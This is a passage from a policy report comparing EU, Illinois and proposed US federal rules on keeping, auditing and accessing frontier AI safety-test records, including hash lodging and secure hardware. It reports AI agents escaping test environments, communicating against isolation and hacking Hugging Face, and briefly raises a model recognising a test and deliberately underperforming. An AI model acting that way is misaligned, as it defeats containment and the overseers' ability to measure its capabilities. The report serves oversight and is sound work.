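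A stricter approach is to register the plan before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried its method on 14 existing models, registered the protocol on 25 March 2026, and then applied it to six models released later. The researchers could not have tuned the plan to those six. A frontier developer could do the same by registering its tests before training ends, much as the first version of SB 1047 required. It would need to be able to amend the plan, recording the date and reason for each change.

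Registration would also take time. *Reproducibility* (2025), which favours making it mandatory for AI research, cites a study in which researchers reported more stress and longer projects but still recommended registration. Secrecy is easier to deal with, because the developer could keep the plan and give the outside body only a checksum of it. If the developer later showed an auditor an altered plan, its checksum would not match the registered one.

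Run numbers and counts take less work than registration and reveal almost nothing useful to an attacker. The software should issue the number when a run starts, before anyone can see a result. The published count should separate full runs, pilots and crashes, because a single total would make a developer that spent weeks fixing its test look worse than one that ran a faulty test once. A reader who saw a score of five out of 40 labeled "lowest of five full runs" would know to treat it with suspicion.

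For tests that determine which safeguards a model gets, the law should require a registered plan, automatic run numbers and a published count. An automatic log would be enough for other tests. A new clause should also replace "used in any assessment" with wording that covers every run of a safety test, finished or not, on the version to be released or on a version whose results the developer relies on. The developer would then have to record the score of eight even if its staff had never looked at it. These requirements would not improve a bad test, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) warns that developers may present complete documentation as if it proved the quality of the test.

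## Documentation and audit duties in the European Union, Illinois and Congress

Lawmakers elsewhere have approached the same problem without the replication clause. European Union law already requires developers to document their safety tests and lets regulators ask for the documents. Illinois will require an annual independent audit from 2028. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, licensed outside organisations would assess the largest developers at least every six months.

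### The AI Act's technical documentation

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The rules therefore cover every frontier model on the European market unless the developer rebuts the presumption.

*Article 53* of the Act (European Commission, official online edition) sets the basic duty to draw up technical documentation, including the model's "training and testing process and the results of its evaluation", and keep it up to date. The developer must provide it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. *Annex XI* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) lists the minimum contents. For models with systemic risk, these include a "detailed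 description of the evaluation strategies, including evaluation results", with the criteria and metrics the developer used.

In the 40-task example, a few pages would probably satisfy the annex. The developer would have to describe the hacking tasks, explain what counted as a success and give the score of five. The annex doesn't mention prompts, scaffold code or transcripts, and even a detailed description could leave out the token limit.

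Article 55 of the *EU AI Act* requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". If everyone used the same public protocol, an outsider could re-run a test from a short description, because they would already have most of the procedure. But developers wrote many of their most important hacking and biology tests themselves and keep them private. Annex XI permits this by accepting "other evaluation methodologies".

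The Commission can ask for much more than the annex lists. Under Article 91, it may request "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether a developer is complying. It could ask for the transcripts, or for a list of every run on the 40 tasks, published or not. A developer that left the score of eight off that list would risk a fine for supplying incomplete or misleading information. This power is a strong tool against cherry-picking if officials think to use it, but the Commission can obtain only what the developer still has. A developer that had deleted its transcripts could truthfully answer that none existed, and it would have broken the Act only if the remaining description was not detailed enough.

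*Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model itself when the information it has received is insufficient, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing and request access to the model, including its source code. Developers therefore have a practical reason to keep good records, since poor ones make an intrusive inspection more likely. But the Office's own test would usually be an independent confirmation. The Office couldn't re-run the developer's original test if the developer had never written down how it was done.

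### What the Code of Practice adds

The European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to show developers how they could meet these duties. Its part on dangerous models is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter.

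The Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test setting, and external validity means the result reliably indicates how the model behaves outside that setting. The Code defines reproducibility as the ability to get "consistent model evaluation results" with the same input data, computational techniques, code and conditions, so that other researchers and engineers can check or improve on the results.

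As written, this goes further than the replication clause, which did not require that a re-run give consistent results. "Consistent" has to mean that the results differ by no more than chance would explain.

The Code is weaker on how a developer proves reproducibility. Its examples include:

- peer review, or reproduction by independent third parties
- secure release to the AI Office of "adequate amounts" of test data, code, documentation, details of the computing environment and elicitation techniques
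- use of publicly available interfaces, technical standards and tools

The Code joins the items with "and/or", so a developer can argue that any one of them is enough. A developer that did everything in the second item would hand over most of a complete test record. One that relied on the third could point out that it had used a free public tool such as AISI's Inspect, but an outsider could not learn the prompts or the token limit from that alone.

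#### All relevant results and five random samples

Before release, a developer that has signed the Code must send the AI Office a Model Report. Under Measure 7.3, the report must contain "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks" and describe how the developer ran and scored each evaluation and how it elicited the model's abilities. It must also compare scores across model versions and evaluation settings.

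This wording deals with completeness better than "used in any assessment" did. The developer whose model scored five with one scaffold and eight with the other would have to report both, because a higher score on the same tasks is relevant to how dangerous the model is. The developer also could not easily dismiss the stronger scaffold as unrealistic, because the Code requires elicitation at least as good as the relevant attackers could manage, and capable attackers can build scaffolds too. But the developer still decides which results are relevant, so an abandoned test or a run with a technical fault could go unreported.

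The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk. Five samples let an official see what the test looked like and notice gross faults, such as a model that refused every task, but they are a poor way to catch a scoring error. If the grader missed one success among 40 transcripts, five random transcripts would have a 12.5% chance of including it. The Office would need 36 transcripts for a 90% chance.

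The Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, and doing so would largely solve the problem. It would also be sensible for the Office to choose the samples itself, because it cannot know whether the developer's five were chosen at random.

The Office normally receives the report by the day of release, with only the redactions that national security laws require. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version first.

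#### Ten years, but of what?

Measure 10.1 of the Code requires signatories to keep a "detailed description" of their model evaluations, including results and strategies, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The replication clause would have required companies to keep records longer only for a model that stayed on sale for more than five years. The Code's period has no obvious starting point for a model that a company uses only in-house.

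The measure doesn't expressly cover transcripts. But a signatory has to be able to supply more samples when the AI Office asks, which it can't do if it has deleted the transcripts. The Code doesn't specify how long this duty lasts. A careful developer would keep the transcripts for the full ten years, since storage costs little.

Three gaps remain:

- Developers must also run "lighter-touch" evaluations during a model's development, and these are exempt from the rules on rigour. A checkpoint test therefore need not be reproducible, although the developer still has to keep a description of it.
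- A developer may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's test runs without the evaluator's permission. This stops companies from learning the evaluator's questions, but it means the evaluator may hold the only transcripts. The Code doesn't require evaluators to keep them.
- The rule against tampering is in the wrong chapter. According to LexBlog, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary, signatories must protect certain documents from "unintended alterations". That rule belongs to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, which leaves the extra documentation on systemic risk, including test results, to Measure 10.1. The measure has no such rule.

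#### A partial form of registration

The Code also includes part of what California dropped in August 2024. Each signatory must write a framework that defines measurable risk tiers and explains what safeguards each would require. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. Every later version must have a number, a date and an explanation of the changes.

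A developer that loosened its limits after seeing a bad score would therefore leave a dated record in a regulator's files. This works best for a company's second and later models, because the framework is already on file when testing begins. A company could finish testing its first model before approving the framework. The tiers also describe abilities in general terms. A framework might mention "substantial help with attacks on well-defended networks" without stating that six successes out of 40 would count as substantial.

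### Who signed, and how enforcement stands

Signing the Code is voluntary. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta had declined. Under Article 53, a developer that doesn't follow the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Meta must still produce the description that Annex XI requires, but it hasn't promised five random samples or accepted the Code's definition of reproducibility.

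Under Article 53 of the Act, developers "may rely on" codes of practice to demonstrate compliance. The article grants a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company complies, to those that follow formal European standards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, overstates the benefit of signing the Code when it describes it as a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's text of the Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Breaking a promise in the Code isn't automatically an offence either. A signatory that kept too few records would lose its easiest way of proving compliance, but any fine would have to be based on the Act itself.

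The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission had to wait another year before it could enforce them by requesting information, gaining access to models or ordering recalls. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

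The Commission may soon put these powers to their first serious test. On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Test transcripts are likely to be central evidence, and Anthropic, at least, has kept hundreds of millions of them. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) noted that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside the Act. If they are right, the Commission may have trouble demanding records of tests on unreleased models.

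The AI Office may also have too few staff to read the 40 transcripts it can request. When the Code came out, its chairs warned that the Office needed many more technical experts, and they supported a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

### Illinois and the annual audit

Unlike the other Illinois bill, the enacted *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538) has no replication clause and relies on an outside auditor instead. It otherwise resembles the current California and New York laws and has the same five-year retention rule for redacted information.

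From 1 January 2028, each developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with section 10 of the act. That section requires the developer to follow its own safety framework and publish summaries of its test results, and prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A thorough auditor therefore has to check whether the published 12.5% was true and whether leaving out the other run made it misleading.

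The law gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published. It doesn't expressly require the developer to create those materials, and the only documents it expressly requires developers to keep are redacted information and the audit report. They must keep these for as long as "a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". New York's replication clause applied nearly the same period to records of the tests. Because the Illinois wording doesn't specify which frontier model, a company that always has one on the market would arguably have to keep every audit report indefinitely.

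#### Could an auditor do the job without test records?

An auditor could do part of the job by using minutes, emails and interviews to establish whether the developer held the meetings it promised in its framework and whether the right people approved the release. The auditor could also watch staff run a current test.

If the developer has deleted the 40 transcripts and scores, the auditor can confirm that the system card gives 12.5% and that staff remember that figure, but not that the model solved five tasks. Re-running the test might help if the model still exists, but it is unclear whether "materials" includes access to the model and enough computing power to test it. The auditor might also arrive almost a year after the release, when the engineers who ran the test have moved to other projects.

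The audit puts some indirect pressure on developers to keep records, because few would want to publish a finding that test files were missing. The auditor's report must assess the company's internal controls in detail, recommend improvements where the company has materially departed from the law, and describe the information the auditor reviewed. A good auditor would note any missing files, and the developer would have to publish that finding within 30 days, subject to redactions.

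In Illinois, as in New York, a developer could make a binding promise in its framework to keep full test records. In Illinois, an auditor would also check every year whether the developer had kept that promise.

A developer that has the transcripts and refuses to show them faces a greater risk of penalties than one that deleted them. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to have the audit done as the law requires, and up to $3 million for each later failure. An audit without the required access arguably doesn't meet that requirement. The list of violations that carry penalties doesn't include deleting the transcripts before the auditor arrives or destroying the audit report.

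#### Reading without taking notes

To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict "note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials". Some limits are reasonable, because a transcript of a successful attack is close to a set of instructions for repeating it. But a ban on notes could make a large test nearly impossible to audit.

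If the 40 transcripts were as long as the average one that Bjarnason and colleagues collected, they would contain roughly 13 million words. Reading them at 250 words a minute, 40 hours a week, would take about 21 weeks. Much of that text is repetition, but even a tenth of it would be too much to remember without notes. The auditor would realistically need to search the transcripts with software run on the developer's computers. The law should have guaranteed the right to do that and to leave working notes in a locked archive on site. As it stands, a second auditor might have nothing to check the first one's work against.

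#### Machine-readable summaries

Illinois requires developers to publish summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would make it easy to collect every developer's scores and notice that a test had disappeared between two models, or that a limit had moved from 15% to 20%. But the format can't show whether a score such as "5 of 40" is correct. It would be more useful if the state also prescribed the fields, such as the token limit and the number of full runs, but the law requires only summaries.

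### The FRONTIER Act in Congress

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. Neither chamber appears to have passed it by early December. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and a member would have to reintroduce it.

The bill has two levels of outside review. The lower one applies to companies that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They would need an annual audit much like the one in Illinois, and could impose the same restrictions on copying and notes. The federal auditor would have wider access, covering "records, personnel, systems" as well as materials, but the narrower task of checking whether the company followed its own framework. The audit would verify the published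 test results only if the framework required it.

The upper level would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its safeguards were adequate. This is more demanding than checking whether the company had followed its own rules. The organisation would report to the department at least every six months.

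#### Supporting materials

Section 5(l), the bill's most relevant provision for test records, would require both the company and the verification organisation to keep each assessment report and "materials supporting the report" for at least five years after the assessment. The Commerce Department and the Attorney General could see all of these records unredacted on request.

If the organisation relied on the 40-task test, the scores and transcripts it examined would very likely count as supporting materials. Having copies held by two parties would make the records much harder to delete or alter unnoticed, which is an advantage over every other text discussed here. But the bill doesn't specify how detailed supporting materials must be. If the organisation read only a two-page summary of the test, the summary might be the only supporting material.

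The provision also doesn't solve the problem of the second run. A run that the organisation never heard about can't have supported its report, so the company could discard the record of that run. The company might even argue that a score of eight contradicted the report and so didn't "support" it, though a court would probably reject that literal reading. The organisation's best protection is its right of access, which would let it ask for a log of every run. The organisation would also have to disclose any material limit on its access. The company could impose security rules, but only if they were "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

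The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". The bill is the only one of the three texts that expressly lets a government order such a check. The assessor would reproduce the earlier assessment's findings, which might not involve rerunning the developer's tests. To rerun them, the assessor would need the detailed records that the bill doesn't clearly require.

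Under the enforcement provisions, a company could owe up to $1 million a day for denying the verification organisation access, but the list of violations that carry fines omits the duties to keep supporting materials and to show them to the government. This may be a drafting mistake. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order compliance, although an order can't restore deleted files. The verification organisation's copy would probably be safer than the company's, because the department must provide for revoking the organisation's licence if it fails in its duties.

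Under the bill, a developer may not knowingly "convey a false impression" about its test results in the report it publishes with a model. Publishing a score of five and concealing a score of eight would fit that description, but someone would have to prove that the developer did so knowingly.

#### Pre-emption

The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The Illinois audit falls under third-party auditing. Because the bill covers enforcement as well as adoption, it suggests that existing laws would be at risk too, though a state could argue that the word "new" protects them.

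A state replication clause might survive the bill. The original clause only required a developer to keep information in its own files, which involves no disclosure, auditor or incident report, so the bill, read literally, doesn't cover it. Developers would argue that a duty to keep records for "third parties" to use amounts to auditing, and a court could also find that the duty interfered with the federal scheme. A requirement to hand the records over would be much less likely to survive, because the bill expressly covers state laws that require disclosure of test results and methods.

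### Which comes closest to the replication clause?

The European rules come closest to a duty to keep replication-sufficient records, mainly because of the Code. Of the three texts, only the Code requires tests to be reproducible, and its requirement for all relevant results covers unpublished runs better than the replication clause did. The FRONTIER Act is second and Illinois a distant third. The Act's duty to keep supporting materials is more explicit than anything in the Code, but it depends on what the verification organisation chooses to examine, and the bill isn't law.

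| | EU AI Act and Code | Illinois | FRONTIER Act, largest developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force; Code voluntary | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Bill, not passed |
| What the developer must keep | Description of tests and results | Audit report and redacted information | Assessment reports and supporting materials |
| Level of detail | "Detailed"; the Code also requires reproducibility | None set for tests | None set |
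| For how long | Ten years after release, under the Code | Audit report: deployment plus five years; redacted information: five years | Five years after the assessment |
| Who may demand it | AI Office and Commission; national authorities for the basic documentation | Auditor; state officials can request the audit report, with redactions | Verification organisation, Commerce Department and Attorney General |
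| Penalty | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, for breaching the Act | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, but not for deleting records | Up to $1 million a day for denying the organisation access; no fine for deleting records |
| Missing, compared with the clause | A binding duty to keep enough detail for a re-run | Any express duty to keep test records | A set level of detail, and any duty to keep tests the organisation did not examine |

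## Who may read the records

The replication clause required developers to write test records that third parties could follow, but it gave no third party a right to read them. The drafters in both states did create such rights elsewhere in the same bills. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) let the Attorney General demand the full safety protocol and the full annual audit report. It also required companies that operated very large computing clusters to keep their customer-screening records for seven years and hand them over on request.

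New York's signed act followed the same pattern. Under the State Senate's text, the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division could read the safety protocol, with only the redactions that federal law required. The protocol had to describe the testing procedure in detail, so officials could have learned from it how the developer in the 40-task example planned to test its model, but not that the model solved five tasks.

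California's bill gave access to one outsider, the annual auditor, who had to check compliance with the whole section, including the replication clause, and could see unredacted materials "as necessary" to do so. The New York State Senate's A print included a similar audit requirement, but the legislature removed it before passing the bill, along with legal protection for employees who reported serious risks. Under the signed act, nobody outside the company could have read the test records unless the developer agreed or was forced by legal process to share them.

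### What an attorney general can demand

State attorneys general can demand documents when they investigate a company, even if no AI law mentions access. In California, the head of a state department may inspect and copy records, subpoena documents and submit written questions (Public.Law, *Government Code section 11181*). If the company refuses, the department can go to court and show that it served the subpoena properly (Public.Law, *Government Code section 11187*). In Brovelli v. Superior Court, which reached the California Supreme Court, a lower court had fined a company $500 and ordered its officers jailed until it produced the documents.

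New York's Attorney General has broad authority to investigate "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" by businesses, according to *Understanding New York Executive Law § 63 (12) and its Potential Impact* (Allen and Vacco, 2024). In a case published on Leagle, a New York court held that this authority covered subpoenas to magazine subscription agents over allegedly deceptive renewal notices. A system card that misled customers about a model's safety could plausibly justify a subpoena too.

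Attorneys general have already used such powers to investigate safety testing. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents with the usual safeguards off. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) recounts that the agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another but found a way to communicate, got onto the internet together and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. In August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws. California's Attorney General served another at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing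 cybersecurity incident notices* reports that the California subpoena seeks details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose.

*Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) is much broader than the replication clause. It demands all documents on the testing that led to the break-in, and all materials on any current or past test that prompted an OpenAI model to attempt advanced hacking. Read literally, this covers every such test, published or not, including crashed and abandoned runs. If a relevant document no longer exists, OpenAI must describe it and explain who destroyed it, when, how and why.

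By default, Alabama's subpoena calls for documents as page-sized images with searchable text, a format better suited to reading records than to repeating tests. If the 40 transcripts were as long as the average one Bjarnason and colleagues collected, they would fill about 23,000 pages at 3,000 characters a page. Investigators could search those pages but could not run a scaffold or a simulated network from them. They would need to agree with OpenAI on another format for the code and disk images, which the instructions allow.

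An attorney general also needs a reason to start investigating, though not necessarily an accident. In June, before the break-in, New York's Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI about its deep learning models and internal policies as well as advertising and health data, according to a source in Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). But a developer that quietly publishes a score of five instead of eight gives officials little to notice. A subpoena also can't recover files that the developer deleted long before. The replication clause would have helped most with this second problem, because it would have required the developer to keep the files until investigators had a reason to ask for them.

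### What a litigant can obtain

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through discovery. Neither version of New York's act lets private citizens sue over a violation, such as a missing test file. But a hospital whose network an AI agent had attacked could sue the developer for negligence under ordinary law and ask for its hacking tests, because they would show what the developer knew about the model before releasing it. Discovery can reach internal tests, as it did when New Mexico's attorney general obtained Meta's chatbot test results through a lawsuit.

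In federal court, a request for documents must be relevant to the case and proportionate to what is at stake. The judge can issue a protective order that limits who sees them. The hospital's expert might therefore regrade all 40 transcripts, find the success that the grader missed, and be forbidden to tell anyone outside the case. If the parties settled, the public might never learn about it.

Developers may try to withhold files by arguing that lawyers directed the testing. Alabama's instructions require OpenAI to list each document it withholds, with the author, the date and the basis for the claim. A record required by statute would be harder to withhold, because the developer would have had to create it even if no lawsuit was expected.

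Federal courts can also punish deletion. If a judge finds that a company destroyed electronic files to keep them from its opponent, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the files were damaging to the company. But the duty to preserve evidence generally begins only when the company can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. A developer that routinely deletes transcripts 90 days after each release, before anyone has complained, would probably not be punished.

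### Four kinds of reader

A regulator could do more with the records than anyone else, because it could compare records from several developers and use its legal powers when it found a problem. For example, it might notice that one company allowed its model 50 million tokens per hacking task while another allowed 2.5 million, and demand an explanation.

Regulators often lack skilled staff. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that the New York department that will house the new AI office lacks the necessary expertise. The office will also receive too little information to check a test. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, large developers will send it confidential summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, and a summary usually won't contain enough detail even to recompute the results.

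The office could get expert help from other government bodies, since the law lets it share these summaries and incident reports with them. Narayan suggests sharing reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. The 2007 version of California's code, which Justia reproduces, had a comparable rule that let the Attorney General share documents obtained in investigations with any agency that agreed to keep them confidential.

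A hired auditor has more time than a regulator, and can spend weeks at the company, interview the engineers and read transcripts that no regulator would get to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) bases its proposal on this kind of deep access to private information. It sets out four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the developer.

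The auditor is less independent because the developer pays the bill and can hire somebody else next year. SB 1047 would have partly countered this by letting the state fine auditors who intentionally or recklessly broke the audit rules. Outsiders also have to trust the auditor's conclusion, because they can't see the evidence. Illinois will make this worse by letting developers restrict copying and note-taking.

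Independent researchers have no fee to lose and can build a reputation by finding mistakes. Given files from several developers, they could measure how often graders miss successes, or whether companies tend to use weaker scaffolds when testing for dangerous capabilities than on tests whose results they advertise. But none of the state laws discussed here gives researchers a right to the files, so they depend on invitations from developers, who can stop inviting anyone who publishes an unwelcome result. Some would also fail the standard that Vishwarupe and colleagues set for auditors, because a small university group may have the expertise and independence but no established process for protecting sensitive information.

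The public could use a small part of the record well, such as the token limit, the number of attempts and the number of full runs. Journalists and rival companies would soon spot a figure that had changed without explanation. Although most people could add up 40 scores, few could tell whether a failed attack had nearly succeeded.

Freedom-of-information laws won't give the public the rest. SB 1047 exempted the Attorney General's copies of the protocol and the audit report from them. New York's amended law exempts incident reports. It also appears to exempt the summaries of internal risk, but that exemption cites section 1421, and the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A requester could try to exploit the mistake, but a court would probably correct it.

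### Running the test again

To re-run a test, a reader needs the file, the model and enough computing power. Repeating a test like the 40-task example would cost about $400 at the price AISI paid, so computing is not the main obstacle. Running 50 such tests five times each would cost about $100,000, which a regulator could afford but most university groups could not.

Access to the model is harder to get than access to the records. If the original test ran with the safeguards off, the developer has to give outsiders an account on the same unprotected version before they can repeat it.

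The Hugging Face break-in gives developers a good reason not to hand out such accounts freely. OpenAI failed to contain its own agents during a test with the safeguards off, and a university that repeated the test on its ordinary network might do worse. Outsiders should therefore do this work on an isolated system run by the developer or a government. A bill introduced in the U.S. Senate would have the Department of Energy offer classified testing of advanced AI systems, with independent third-party assessments where feasible. Classified testing would suit biology and hacking tests, but it would exclude most academics and nearly all foreign researchers.

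The outsider also has to know that the developer has connected the right model. If somebody the outsider trusts can calculate the model's checksum on the server, comparing it with the one in the record would settle this. Otherwise the outsider could resend some of the recorded prompts and see whether the success rate looks similar, but this would not reveal a small change to the model.

### Objections to wider access

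The record of a safety test can contain commercially valuable work. A scaffold that makes a model better at hacking may also make it better at ordinary programming, and notes on 20 failed prompts could save a competitor weeks. This is a good reason to keep rivals out but a much weaker reason to keep officials out, because governments routinely handle company secrets and can face legal consequences for leaking them. Auditors who work for two developers are a harder case, because they can't forget what they learned at the first when they move to the second. A contract could bar them from working for a competitor for a year, but so few people can do this work that the rule might leave some developers without an auditor.

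The most serious objection to opening the records widely is that some of their content is dangerous, particularly in biology. A hacking transcript becomes much less dangerous once the software's makers have fixed the flaw and users have installed the update, so developers could open many of these transcripts to more readers after a delay. But a method for making a pathogen more harmful may still be dangerous in 20 years. Most fields other than the transcripts are harmless, so a law could open those widely and restrict the transcripts.

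Test questions can also leak. If the 40 tasks appear online, developers may train later models on them, perhaps by accident. The next model might then solve 20 tasks because it has seen the answers. On a test of dangerous ability, an inflated score at least errs on the side of caution, since it triggers safeguards the model may not need. It would be worse if a model learned to recognise the test and deliberately did badly. Test designers can reduce both risks by releasing only retired tasks, or by publishing ten tasks as examples and keeping the other 30 secret. A researcher who needs all 40 should see them under supervision.

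Records of a trial with volunteers may include personal data such as each person's education, work history and mistakes. Replacing names with codes protects most people and doesn't affect anyone's ability to recompute the results. In a small trial, though, other details can still identify a volunteer who is, for instance, the only former vaccine researcher from a particular town, so somebody has to check for such details before sharing the file.

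Employees have privacy interests too. New York's signed act let developers redact the published protocol to protect them. The Alabama Attorney General's Office wants OpenAI to identify every employee involved in the testing that led to the break-in and everyone who has raised a concern about the safety of any model testing. Investigators need those names to establish who did what, but an outside researcher can check a score without them.

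The last objection is that an archive of every developer's test records would be a prime target for thieves. A single break-in could expose attack transcripts, biology tests and scaffolds from the whole industry. This is a convincing argument against a central archive, but it has little force if each developer keeps its own files and lets approved readers consult them there. The developer can then alter or delete the files, however, which is the problem hashes address.

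### Redacted copies and reading rooms

Redaction is the easiest compromise. The developer copies the file, removes the dangerous or private passages, marks each gap with a reason and keeps the original. An auditor should check some of the gaps against the original, because otherwise the developer alone decides what counts as dangerous.

In the 40-task example, the copy would omit most of the five successful transcripts and parts of the failed ones, since an attack that nearly worked can be useful to a criminal. A reader could still recompute the total from the stored scores and reconstruct much of what the staff did. Regrading would be difficult, because the missing passages are often the ones that show whether an attempt succeeded.

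Readers can still consult those passages in a supervised reading room. The operator first checks the reader's identity, expertise and conflicts of interest. The reader then searches the full files on a computer with no internet connection, and the operator logs the searches. Before any notes leave the room, a reviewer checks them for dangerous or private details. The US Census Bureau already uses a similar process for researchers who study confidential data in its secure centres.

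The room's usefulness would depend largely on who reviews the notes and what software is available. If the developer reviews the notes, it can block an embarrassing finding by calling it dangerous, so an independent body should review them, on limited grounds and with a deadline. The reader will want an AI model to search the transcripts first, preferably one made by a company other than the developer.

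### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the owner of the computer is not supposed to be able to look into. Engineers call this a trusted execution environment. It lets an outsider test a model without seeing its weights, while the developer never sees the questions. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer encrypts the model and the outside tester encrypts the questions. Both inspect the program that will run the test and agree on what it may reveal, such as the total score.
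2. The processor loads the program and signs a statement that identifies exactly what it has loaded, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
3. Each side checks the statement. If it matches the agreed program, they send the keys that unlock the model and the questions inside the protected area.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed result, with a signature that ties it to that program, model and set of questions.

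*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype of such a system, which ran typical benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an openly available model. The prototype shows that the idea works for fairly simple tests on a model below the frontier threshold. A hacking test is much harder to fit into protected hardware, because a frontier model runs on many chips at once and may spend hours attacking several simulated computers.

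Both sides also have to trust the hardware. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes an attack in which someone with physical access to a server taps its memory and extracts secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors. The developer often controls the servers, so an outside tester with valuable questions would be safer if a government laboratory or a cloud company acceptable to both sides hosted the test.

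Releasing only the total score creates another problem, because nobody reads the transcripts. If the grader is faulty, the hardware will certify the wrong score. The two sides should therefore agree that the program will also save encrypted transcripts, which a vetted reader can open if the score looks odd.

### Lodging a hash

A cryptographic hash is a checksum that nobody can feasibly reproduce with a different file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns "hello" into a hash that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody can work backwards from a hash to a long, unpredictable file, so a developer can give an outside body the hash of such a record without revealing the record.

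For the 40-task test, the process would go as follows:

1. When the run ends, the test software packs the transcripts, scores and settings into one file and adds a long random number.
2. The software calculates the hash and sends it to the outside body. The file stays with the developer.
3. The outside body stores the hash with the date and returns a signed receipt.
4. Years later, an authorised reader receives the file, calculates the hash again and compares the two. If they differ, somebody has changed the file.

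The random number matters most when the developer lodges a hash of something short, such as the score. There are only 41 possible scores, from 0 to 40, so without the random number anyone could hash all 41 and see which one matched.

Lodging a hash takes little time. A server that reads 500 megabytes a second could hash the whole 220-gigabyte record in a little over seven minutes. The outside body would hold only a few dozen characters per test, which would be useless to a thief. If the developer later deleted the file, the body would still have proof that the developer had lodged a record, and an auditor could ask where it was.

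Hashes can also make spot checks more reliable. The developer hashes each transcript together with its own random number, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains, and lodges that hash. To prove later that transcript 17 belongs to the original record, the developer has to show only that transcript, its random number and at most six other hashes. An auditor can then choose transcripts at random, and the developer can't substitute more convenient ones but doesn't have to reveal more than the auditor needs.

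A matching hash proves that the file existed when the developer lodged the hash and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its contents are true. If staff invent 40 transcripts and then hash them, the hashes will still match. Nor can a hash show that the named model produced the transcripts, that the grader was right or that the test was well designed.

A hash also cannot prove that no other runs exist. The developer whose model scored five and then eight could submit a hash for only the first run. It could also submit both hashes and show an auditor only the lower-scoring file, but the outside body can prevent this by counting the hashes and telling the auditor to expect two files.

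Combining hashes with sequential run numbers would make it harder to hide test runs. The test software would file a numbered hash of the settings when each run starts and another of the results when it ends, so an abandoned run would leave an opening entry with no closing one. A run outside the software would leave no entry, and an auditor could find it only from other evidence, such as the servers' request counts.

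## What record-keeping duties changed in laboratories, clinical trials and auditing

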